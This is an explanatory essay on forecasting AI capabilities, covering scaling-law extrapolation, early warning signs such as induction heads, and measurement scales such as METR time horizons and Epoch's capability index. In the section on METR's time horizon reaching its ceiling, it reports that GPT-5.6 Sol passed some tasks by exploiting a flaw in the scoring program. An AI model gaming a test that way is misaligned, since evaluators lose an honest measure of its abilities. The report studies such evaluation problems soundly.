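If one part of a circuit regularly forms before the rest, it could serve as a warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this with induction heads by training 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed. The ability to copy repeated text appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the seed. The head that records the previous token formed a median of 975 steps earlier, and the networks formed it in almost exactly the same order as they learned to copy. They also crossed a training-loss threshold in the same order, but only about 50 steps before they could copy.

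The warning sign can produce false alarms. Howe showed this by building an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful in itself. All ten networks that could not learn to copy in this language still showed the warning sign. Combining it with early signs of copying eliminated the false alarms. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher and used tiny networks, although the early head also appeared before the copying ability in public models from the Pythia and OLMo families.

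None of these experiments on chance involved a frontier model. The largest models trained from scratch with many seeds had 410 million parameters, less than a four-hundredth of GPT-3's 175 billion. Training a frontier model repeatedly would cost too much, so outsiders normally see one result and can't tell whether another seed would have done better. Larger models succeeded more reliably on the simple Pythia tasks, which suggests luck matters mainly for abilities a model is only just large enough to learn. Frontier models may have such abilities too, but Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated skills.

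Induction heads are little help in predicting what frontier models will be able to do next. In the Pythia models that Howe examined, they appeared after about 2 billion tokens of training text, less than 1% of the total. There is no known circuit for the abilities that matter for AGI, such as carrying out a long research project, so forecasters can't watch for the first part of one to form.

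## Can results from small models predict what larger ones will do?

Researchers who can't watch a new ability form inside a frontier model can still train a series of small models, measure how they improve with size, and extrapolate. Small models are attractive because they take much less compute to train. If developers increase parameters and training text at the same rate, compute grows with the square of model size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

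### From compute to loss to score

Researchers usually start by fitting a scaling law to the losses of small models and extrapolating it to the compute of a larger one. They then use a second curve to convert the predicted loss into a score on a downstream task, such as answering exam questions. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) explain that researchers predict loss first because scores are noisy when plotted directly against compute or parameters. Models with the same loss, however, tend to score about equally well, as Du and colleagues also found.

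For the first step, researchers often use

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens of training text, and *E* the floor. The other letters are constants to estimate. For the second step, one choice is an S-shaped curve,

*S* = *g* + (1 − *g*)/(1 + e^(*k*(*L* − *m*))),

where *S* is the score, *g* the score from guessing, *m* the loss at which a model is halfway between guessing and full marks, and *k* the steepness of the curve.

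Both steps can go wrong. Suppose a researcher has three small runs, and two scaling laws fit them almost equally well, 2 + 2/*C*^0.1 and 1 + 3/*C*^0.0613, where *C* is training compute. The task is a four-option test with *k* = 10 and *m* = 2.4.

| Training compute (smallest run = 1) | Loss if the floor is 2 | Loss if the floor is 1 | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 25% |
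| 10 | 3.59 | 3.60 | 25% |
| 100 | 3.26 | 3.26 | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 45% or 82% |

Within the range of the small runs, the two laws never differ by more than about 0.02, so a little noise would hide which floor is right. At 10,000 times the compute of the largest small run, they differ by 0.22. The second step has a worse problem, because all three small models score at chance and their scores don't show where the curve begins to rise. Even a researcher who knew the exact curve could not say whether to expect 45% or 82%.

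The second curve can also shift when the training data changes. In *Capability Salience Vector* (2025), Ge, Xing and colleagues trained two series of models of the same design on the same sources in different proportions. With equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known successful forecast of this kind. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It extrapolated from models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and reports that the prediction was highly accurate.

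OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, directly from compute, without first predicting the loss. The smaller models, with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, attempted each problem many times, and the researchers recorded the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeeded. They found that the average of −log(pass rate) fell roughly as a power of compute, much as loss does.

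OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training finished. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Most of the other predictions were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

This is good evidence that developers can predict some abilities over a thousandfold increase in compute. It is weaker evidence about new abilities, because the fit requires problems that every small model solves at least once. This excludes the problems on which GPT-4 might have done something the smaller models could not do at all. The average logarithm of the pass rate also isn't the usual benchmark score. If a model's pass rates on two problems are 90% and 10%, the ordinary average is 50%, while the average logarithm corresponds to a pass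 rate of 30%. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute.

On another task, Hindsight Neglect, extrapolating from small models would have given the wrong prediction. The task comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In the prompt's worked examples, good bets always win and bad bets always lose, so a model may learn to judge a bet by its outcome. It then gets a question in which the outcome doesn't match the odds, such as one about a foolish bet that paid off. A forecaster extrapolating the downward trend of smaller models would have expected GPT-4 to do even worse, but OpenAI reports that GPT-4 reversed the trend.

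### How often the fits hold

Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that multiple-choice scores follow compute less closely than the probability of the right answer does, because the scores also depend on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options. The link to compute weakens when researchers divide the probability of the right answer by the total probability of the listed options, and again when they mark each question right or wrong.

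Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the three wrong options 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, so the right answer has 25% of the total across the four options. A larger model doubles the probability of the right answer to 0.04 but raises the most likely wrong option to 0.10. The probability of the right answer scales smoothly, but its share is still 25% and the model still gets the question wrong.

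Schaeffer and colleagues suggest separately forecasting the probability that a model gives to each wrong option on each question. This might be possible, because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has yet shown that such forecasts would work.

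Lourie and colleagues measured how common these failures are by re-examining 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and others, which had reported that downstream performance scales reliably. Scores followed a smooth, predictable curve on only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, fluctuated widely, showed no trend, or followed an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate from its flat part.

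Even the choice of text used to measure loss could reverse a conclusion. Researchers tested how well models trained on either C4 or RedPajama, two text collections, answered questions in conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when they measured it on computer code.

The 39% depends partly on how the experiments were run, not only on the tasks. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tasks. They found that CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Forecasters therefore have to check each fit in the setting where they will use it.

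Average scores across many benchmarks are easier to predict than scores on single tasks. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Gadre's group found clearer trends when it combined dozens of benchmarks. These trends can help predict whether the next model will be better overall, but not whether it will have a particular ability.

### Detecting an ability before it shows

The second step has no trend to fit when every existing model scores at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, get around this by finetuning existing models, which means training them a little further on examples of the task. They found that finetuned models start to beat chance at a higher loss, meaning when they are weaker, and that using more examples raises this threshold further.

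They use the pattern to predict the loss at which a model will manage the task without finetuning. They take copies of a model saved at different points in its training and finetune each on different amounts of data. For each amount of data *D*, they describe performance as flat until the loss falls to a threshold and rising in a straight line after that. They then fit a curve, *k*·(log *D*)^α + *C*, to the thresholds and extend it down to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt.

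On four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems), the method predicted the threshold to within 0.1 nats, and often much more closely. (A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms.) In some cases the method worked using models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold.

An error of 0.1 nats can represent a large difference in compute. As an illustration, if the loss is 0.5 nats above its floor and that gap shrinks as a power of compute with an exponent of 0.15, reducing the loss by another 0.1 nats takes about 4.4 times as much compute. The error would then be as large as the fourfold head start. The test was also done in hindsight, since larger public models had already succeeded on all four benchmarks. The method needs training examples for the ability in question.

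In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead measure very small success rates. Their procedure, PassUntil, repeats a question until the model answers correctly, up to about 100,000 attempts. If the first success comes on attempt 5,000, the estimated success rate is 1 in 5,000, whereas an ordinary test would record zero.

One proposal is that the success rate follows e^(−*c*/*N*^α), where *N* is the number of parameters and *c* and α are constants. Suppose a small model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and a model ten times larger succeeds on 0.3% of them. By this formula, the next two tenfold increases in size would raise the rate to about 5% and then 23%. Both starting rates would usually look like zero on a test with 100 questions, so the later rise would look sudden.

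Researchers used models from 30 million parameters upwards to predict the HumanEval score of a 2.4-billion-parameter model before training it, with a deviation of 0.05%. But the final extrapolation was short, because they also had a 1.5-billion-parameter model that, by their recipe, used about 40% as much compute as the larger one. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, by contrast, spanned a thousandfold increase in compute.

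PassUntil doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where a model that knows nothing still succeeds a quarter of the time. It also can't guarantee that success rates will follow the expected curve. On some tasks, Hu and colleagues found that they rose faster than the formula predicts, so an extrapolation from small models would have been too low.

### Replacing the average loss

Average loss weights every token equally, though most tokens have little to do with any given task. Several groups have therefore looked for a better intermediate quantity for predicting scores from compute.

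*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) predicts the performance of larger models from the benchmark scores of about 100 public models, without training new ones. It summarizes the scores with a few underlying capability measures. Model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into these capabilities, but the same S-shaped curves relate the capabilities to performance on harder tasks. The paper reports that several supposedly emergent abilities were predictable from small models, and that simpler tests "precisely predicted" how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, carrying out tasks through a series of actions. The method depends on a wide range of benchmarks on which existing models already score above chance.

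Ge and colleagues still use loss, but they give some tokens more weight than others. Their program finds which tokens in 550 sample texts matter most for a task by adjusting the weights until the weighted loss predicts the scores of smaller public models. In one worked solution to a problem about people swapping balls, the program gave high weights to words that a reader can predict correctly only by tracking who has which ball.

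When tested on larger models, predictions from the weighted loss had typical errors of 4 to 8 percentage points on five of six benchmarks, compared with 15 to 27 points for predictions from ordinary loss. (These are square roots of the mean squared errors in the paper.) On the sixth, HellaSwag, ordinary loss did slightly better. But the method only improves the prediction of scores from losses. It doesn't predict the larger model's losses, so that model has to exist already.

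In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) have a model predict each next token of an expert's written solution. A model that can't yet solve the problem may still assign high probability to the expert's steps. The researchers calculate 80 measures of how well the model's predictions match the solution, such as how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five guesses, with extra weight on rare or uncertain tokens. They then choose the measure that extrapolates best within the early data.

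They tested the idea on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using saved copies from the first 80,000 training steps to predict its accuracy after 1.4 million. Over ten benchmarks, the new measures had an average error of 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a fit based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute. But they were the most accurate on only five of the ten, and on OpenBookQA they missed by 6.9 points while the fit based on compute was almost exact.

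This was also a forecast of a later point in one training run, not of a larger model. Patel and colleagues did predict across model sizes in another experiment, where they used tiny models to rank 25 text collections by how good a billion-parameter model trained on each would be. Using about 1/100,000 of the larger model's compute, they ordered more than 85% of the pairs of collections correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking is easier than predicting a score, though it is often all a developer needs.

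### How small the models can be

An earlier survey found that scaling laws fitted to models with 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* attributes this mainly to poor tuning of hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters. It fits scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tests them on one with 268 million. No law was visible with 4 combinations of settings per model size. The law was clear but imprecise with 64 combinations, and accurate only with 256.

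Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tried four random combinations on the smallest model would have a 72% chance of missing that range, and a miss would distort the fit.

Long extrapolations are unsafe even with good tuning. The laws held over about one order of magnitude, but when the researchers fitted them to separate samples of runs, the estimates of the floor varied widely. This uncertainty matters when comparing two network designs, because the one that is behind in the tested range would eventually overtake the other at untested sizes if each had its own floor, but not if they shared one. The researchers preferred the design that was ahead in the tested range, which was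 also easier to tune.

They conclude that small experiments are useful for improving a model as long as the training data stays the same, because models with equal loss then have equal abilities, even if nobody can predict what those abilities will be. They take this rule from earlier work and check it on a few tasks easy enough for small models. This check can't cover abilities that small models lack, which matter most for forecasting AGI.

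### What happens after pretraining

Nearly all of these methods assume that the larger model will be a scaled-up version of the smaller ones, trained on the same kind of data with the same procedure. They also deal mostly with pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Leaving out the later stages made little difference in 2023, when OpenAI found that GPT-4 scored about the same on multiple-choice exams before and after training on human feedback.

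Training after pretraining can change benchmark scores substantially. In the results that Ge and colleagues list, the public model Qwen2-7B scores 74% on GSM8K and its instruction-tuned version scores 87%, while Yi-6B scores 45% on BBH and its chat version scores 31%. Each pair shares the same pretraining, so a forecast based on pretraining loss would give both versions the same score. Reasoning models make this problem worse because developers train them further, using reinforcement learning, to work through problems at length. This training can now use large amounts of compute that the pretraining loss doesn't reflect.

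Patel and colleagues have begun work on this stage. Across 18 models with reasoning ability, their measures had a rank correlation of 0.81 with performance on six hard benchmarks, where 1 would be a perfect ordering, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss. They also extrapolated the measures over nearly a doubling of one model's later training, with an average error of 3.8% of the measures' range. They have not tested long documents or agents, and they don't know whether the curves hold across model sizes.

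Tools and software add another source of error. GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 when run with different harnesses, and extrapolating from the training of smaller models could not have predicted the difference. Even an accurate extrapolation gives only the score at a certain amount of compute, not when a developer will use that much.

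## Is there a scale on which progress toward AGI can be measured?

A forecaster who can predict a model's benchmark score still has to decide how much progress toward AGI a higher score represents. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no current measure of AI can settle this, because none has a unit that always represents the same amount of ability.

### Order, intervals and ratios

An ordinal scale gives only the order of things, like the finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal amounts of change, so warming from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase as warming from 20°C to 30°C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, which allows statements about multiples. Celsius lacks one, since its zero is the freezing point of water, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Anyone who claims that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down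 assumes at least an interval scale, and anyone who claims that AI is ten times better or is improving exponentially assumes a ratio scale.

Suppose a new model comes out each year, and the models score 2%, 5%, 11%, 20% and 32% on a benchmark. The table also gives these scores in log-odds, a common unit in the theory of testing. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

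| Year | Score | Gain in points | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | – | −3.89 | – |
| 2 | 5% | 3 | −2.94 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 11% | 6 | −2.09 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 20% | 9 | −1.39 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 32% | 12 | −0.75 | 0.63 |

The gains grow every year when measured in percentage points but shrink when measured in log-odds. Both units rank the models in the same order, and the scores alone don't show which is right. The choice of unit also changes forecasts. If the final year's gain repeats every year, the score will reach 99% after 5.6 more years if the gain is measured in percentage points, but after 8.5 if it is measured in log-odds.

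Lewis argues that the right unit depends on what the ability is for. An autopilot that gives the correct control input 99% of the time may be as useless as one that manages 50%, so nearly all the value lies in the last fraction of a percent. In scientific research, by contrast, even a rare breakthrough could be transformative, and a higher success rate would add comparatively little.

Some human abilities have natural units. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. But if one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but that doesn't mean they are 50% better. The test is only loosely related to mathematical ability, so we can use the scores to rank the pupils but not to measure how much their abilities differ.

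### Percentages of the way to AGI

Robin Hanson used an informal percentage scale. Over several years he asked AI researchers how far their own subfield had come in the past twenty years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. Typical answers were 5% to 10%, and he found little sign of acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

Hanson's question is easier to answer than a direct question about dates because researchers know their field's recent past better than its future. But it requires a ratio scale that nobody has defined, and researchers have to estimate the size of problems that the field may not have met yet. Two researchers who agree on the facts could still give very different answers. In the ten-part system whose ability is the product of its parts, someone who counts eight working parts would say 80%, while someone who judges by performance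 would say 1%.

The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues uses tests instead of impressions. It rewards breadth by giving each ability at most ten points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
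| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two releases, a pace that would take it to 100 in early 2029. Extrapolating each ability separately would give no date, because a total of 100 requires full marks in all ten abilities and three did not improve at all. Two of the abilities that contributed to the rise, mathematics and reading, now have full marks and cannot raise the total further.

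Changing the weights has only a moderate effect on the gain. If the three kinds of memory together made up half of the total, GPT-4 would score 25 and GPT-5 would score 48, a gain of 23 points instead of 30. A bigger problem is that a point in one row may not represent as much progress as a point in another. The seven points for reasoning and the single point for general knowledge are comparable only because Hendrycks and colleagues chose to add them.

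### Profiles without a total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI: A Cognitive Framework* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, divides cognition into ten faculties and reports a separate result for each rather than adding them together. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, test how well a system combines the basic ones. If Goertzel and Wigmore are right, an unfinished system would probably do worst on these two.

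Under the framework, evaluators first test the system on a wide range of tasks that its developers have not seen and that an independent party has checked. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty.

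A percentile ranks a system against a sample of people, but equal gains in ability don't produce equal gains in percentile. If ability in the sample follows a bell curve, three equal improvements would take a system from the 50th percentile to the 84th, the 98th and then the 99.9th. A system stays at zero until it outperforms someone in the sample, so the percentile would not show its earliest progress.

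The framework also sets a demanding standard for "human level". One of the profiles in the paper is a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated in people, only about one adult in a thousand would do that. They are related, so the real share is larger, but it can't exceed half.

Burnell and colleagues show only hypothetical profiles, because metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition lack good tests. They also recommend testing a whole system, including its tools. That is closer to how people use AI, but a new harness can then raise a score without any change in the model, as happened with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

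### How long a task takes a person

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. Most of the tasks are in software engineering.

METR hired people to do the tasks and timed them, paying extra for speed or success, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. An attempt failed if the worker gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person one hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Leaving out the failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because slow workers are more likely to run out of time.

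METR then has models attempt the tasks and, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, fits a logistic curve to each model's results. The chance of success is

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−α(log *h* − log *t*))),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* the model's 50% horizon, and α a measure of how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A task of length *h* has a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes 80%.

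METR first estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed on 50% of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes and 80% of tasks lasting 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points determine the whole curve, and the formula gives success rates of 28% on 24-hour tasks, 90% on 7-minute tasks and 95% on 2-minute tasks. The last two percentages are probably too high, since Lewis notes that METR's curves overestimate success on short tasks.

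The result depends on whom METR times. METR's own engineers finished some tasks from METR's codebase about ten times faster than the people it had hired. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the sample of people was very small and biased, and that many of the tasks are unrealistic. If everyone METR timed were twice as fast, every model's horizon would halve, but the rate of growth would stay the same.

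The mixture of tasks can distort the curve in a less obvious way. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes would lower its 50% horizon by about a quarter. This happens because METR fits one curve to all the tasks. Perfect results on short tasks make that curve steeper, so it drops below 50% at a shorter task length.

Hours are a ratio unit, but a model with twice the time horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable. Lewis illustrates this with METR's later estimates, which put Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If capability were proportional to horizon, this minor upgrade would count as more progress than all of AI's earlier history, because the 426-minute increase exceeds Opus 4.5's entire horizon. With horizons measured at 80% success, the upgrade would still count as 40% of all earlier progress.

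He thinks this happens because each equal step in a task's difficulty multiplies the time a person needs, so steady improvement in a model produces exponential growth in its horizon. The percentage of METR's tasks that a model completes rises steadily, and every six points or so correspond to one doubling of the horizon. By that rule, the upgrade from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 was a gain of about eight points.

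### One score from many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research group, avoids dependence on any one set of tasks by combining about 50 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope, meaning how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below scores 27%, so they are three units apart.

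Epoch estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. This lets it compare models that never took the same test, as long as their tests are linked by other models that took more than one test. In the example below, the old benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Model B took both tests.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Ability if the new slope is 1 | Ability if the new slope is 2 |
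|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | – | −1 | −1 |
| B | 88% | 12% | 2 | 2 |
| C | – | 73% | 5 | 3.5 |

If the two benchmarks have the same slope, C is as far ahead of B as B is of A, which looks like steady progress. If the new benchmark is twice as steep, C's lead over B is only half as large as B's lead over A. The scores fit both cases equally well when only one model has taken both benchmarks, so Epoch needs several that have. It has about 200 models, but most have results on fewer than half of the benchmarks.

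Even with complete data, the size of a unit would depend on the assumed curve. Epoch's researchers compared the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and the two fitted about equally well. They also assume that every benchmark's curve has the same shape once shifted and stretched. Lewis points out that without that assumption, the data give only an order.

Elo ratings in chess use the same mathematics, and a lead of 100 points means about a 64% chance of winning. The unit is meaningful there because being good at chess is almost the same as winning games. The ECI measures a tendency to answer benchmark questions correctly, which is further from what people mean by general ability.

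How much OpenAI's models appear to have improved from one to the next depends heavily on the scale used. On an early version of Epoch's index, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 was perhaps twice as large as GPT-4's lead over GPT-3. In minutes of time horizon, it was about 30 times as large. Yet many people had been more impressed by the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Yet the ECI and the 80% time horizon rank models in nearly the same order. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so a steady rise of 14 points a year would mean nearly three doublings a year. Lewis regards the ECI's gentle straight line and the time horizon's steep curve as essentially the same trend in different units.

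The index and METR's results both indicate faster progress since 2024, but Lewis doubts that they count as two separate pieces of evidence. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and reasoning. The new benchmarks' slopes are about 1.5 times as steep on average, and METR's longer tasks seem to separate models more sharply than its short ones. Both measures may therefore have begun to favour what the new models were good at. Lewis calls this far from conclusive, because the new benchmarks may really separate models more sharply, and the index may have adjusted for that correctly.

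AI companies now keep their own versions of the index. OpenAI's rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. In a report of 5 November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that this index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

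### The time horizon reaches its ceiling

METR can measure a model well only if its test set includes some tasks the model solves and some it doesn't. In January 2026, METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). This was still too few for Opus 4.6, released in February. Its estimated 50% horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little left with which to set an upper limit on the model's horizon.

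The width of the interval depends partly on the number of long tasks. If a model solves half of 31 tasks, the standard error of its success rate is nine percentage points. On a curve as shallow as the one for Opus 4.5, nine points correspond to nearly a factor of two in task length, and a 95% interval extends about twice as far as the standard error in each direction. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds another source of error: METR had to guess human completion times more often for the longest tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, expected her colleagues to struggle to build similar tasks long enough to measure models through the end of the year.

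Marcus, a critic of claims about rapid AI progress, replies in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the ceiling exists only at 50% success. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours at 50%, its 80% horizon was about 4 hours, and METR still had harder tasks than that. He is right that a stricter standard keeps the test useful for longer, but it also makes the result more sensitive to faulty tasks. If one task in ten were impossible to pass, a model would need to solve 89% of the others to reach 80% overall.

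Cheating caused a different problem in June 2026, when METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. Suppose a model solves four of ten long tasks honestly, passes three by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if those three runs are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The 50% horizon could therefore be shorter or longer than these tasks, depending on the rule. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could have done honestly, and counting it as success measures a different skill.

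Other sets of tasks have reached the same limit. *Think Fast*, a set of 37 benchmarks, measures how well models do without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5. The curve for Astra therefore fits less well, and the model's time horizon is only a rough estimate.

### METR's update of November 2026

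*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November 2026, presents a new evaluation of abilities relevant to AI research. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The evaluation includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review.

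The models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. In one, they had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored these and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable models, but it is harder to establish how long those tasks take people. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR could time them directly. Having several people spend a month on each task would be expensive. If METR instead estimates the length, and its estimates for the longest tasks are twice too high, the horizons of the best models will also be about twice too high. This would make progress look faster than it was, unlike an error that affects every task equally.

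The judgment tasks have the opposite problem, a floor effect. If none of the evaluations a model designs is useful, researchers cannot tell whether it is close to designing a useful one or has made no progress. A finer score could help, such as how much work an expert would need to repair each design, but people would have to agree on how to grade it. For now, these results show that a model can have a long time horizon on software tasks and still do very poorly on other work that AI researchers do.

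### Dollars and prediction error

Lewis thinks measures based on money are the least bad. The price people will pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. But economic measures can diverge. AI companies' revenue has grown roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment remains hard to see.

METR has proposed its own scale measured in money, the expenditure horizon, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It is the budget at which a person and an AI would achieve the same research improvement. The AI is better value below that budget, but the person is better value above it. METR tried the scale on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Making training 1% faster had taken people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. Six AI models, each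 with up to $10,000 to spend per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Of the two best, GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster.

Money has a true zero, and the contest has no maximum score, so this scale avoids two weaknesses of ordinary benchmarks. But the result comes from one project, and METR considers the human cost very uncertain. A change in wages or in the price of computing would also move the horizon, even if the AI's abilities stayed the same.

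According to the blogger Zvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models, which are language models that have only been pretrained. Perplexity is e^*L*, where *L* is the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among ten equally likely ones. Researchers can measure perplexity precisely, but the size of an improvement still depends on the units used. If the loss falls in equal steps from 2.0 to 1.5 to 1.0, perplexity falls from 7.4 to 4.5 to 2.7, so the second step looks smaller than the first. Lewis compares such measures to human reaction time, which has exact units and is weakly related to intelligence, but nobody would call a person who reacts twice as fast twice as intelligent.

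### From a rate to a distance

The choice of scale rarely matters much for ranking models. ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order. But ranks alone would be useless for measuring the speed of progress, because they depend on how often companies release models. If a company split one large improvement into a hundred small releases, the top rank would climb by a hundred places instead of one.

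Forecasters can use the time horizon, the ECI and the loss to describe rates of change, as long as they state the rates in each scale's own units. They can reasonably say that horizons on METR's tasks have doubled every few months, and predict when they will reach a month, without believing that an hour is a unit of intelligence. The prediction requires only that the trend continue and that METR keep testing in a comparable way. None of these scales justifies the further claim that AI has become twice as capable with each doubling.

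To measure the distance to AGI, a forecaster also has to know which point on the scale corresponds to AGI. The time horizon and the ECI have no such point, so forecasters have to choose one. According to Lewis, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has extrapolated the 80% horizon to thresholds of between about 3 and 125 years of human work. Going from 3 years to 125 would take about 22 months if horizons doubled every four months, but more than five years if doubling slowed to once a year. In either case, the choice assumes that an AI with a long enough horizon on software tasks will also have every other ability, and METR's results on judgment are evidence against that.

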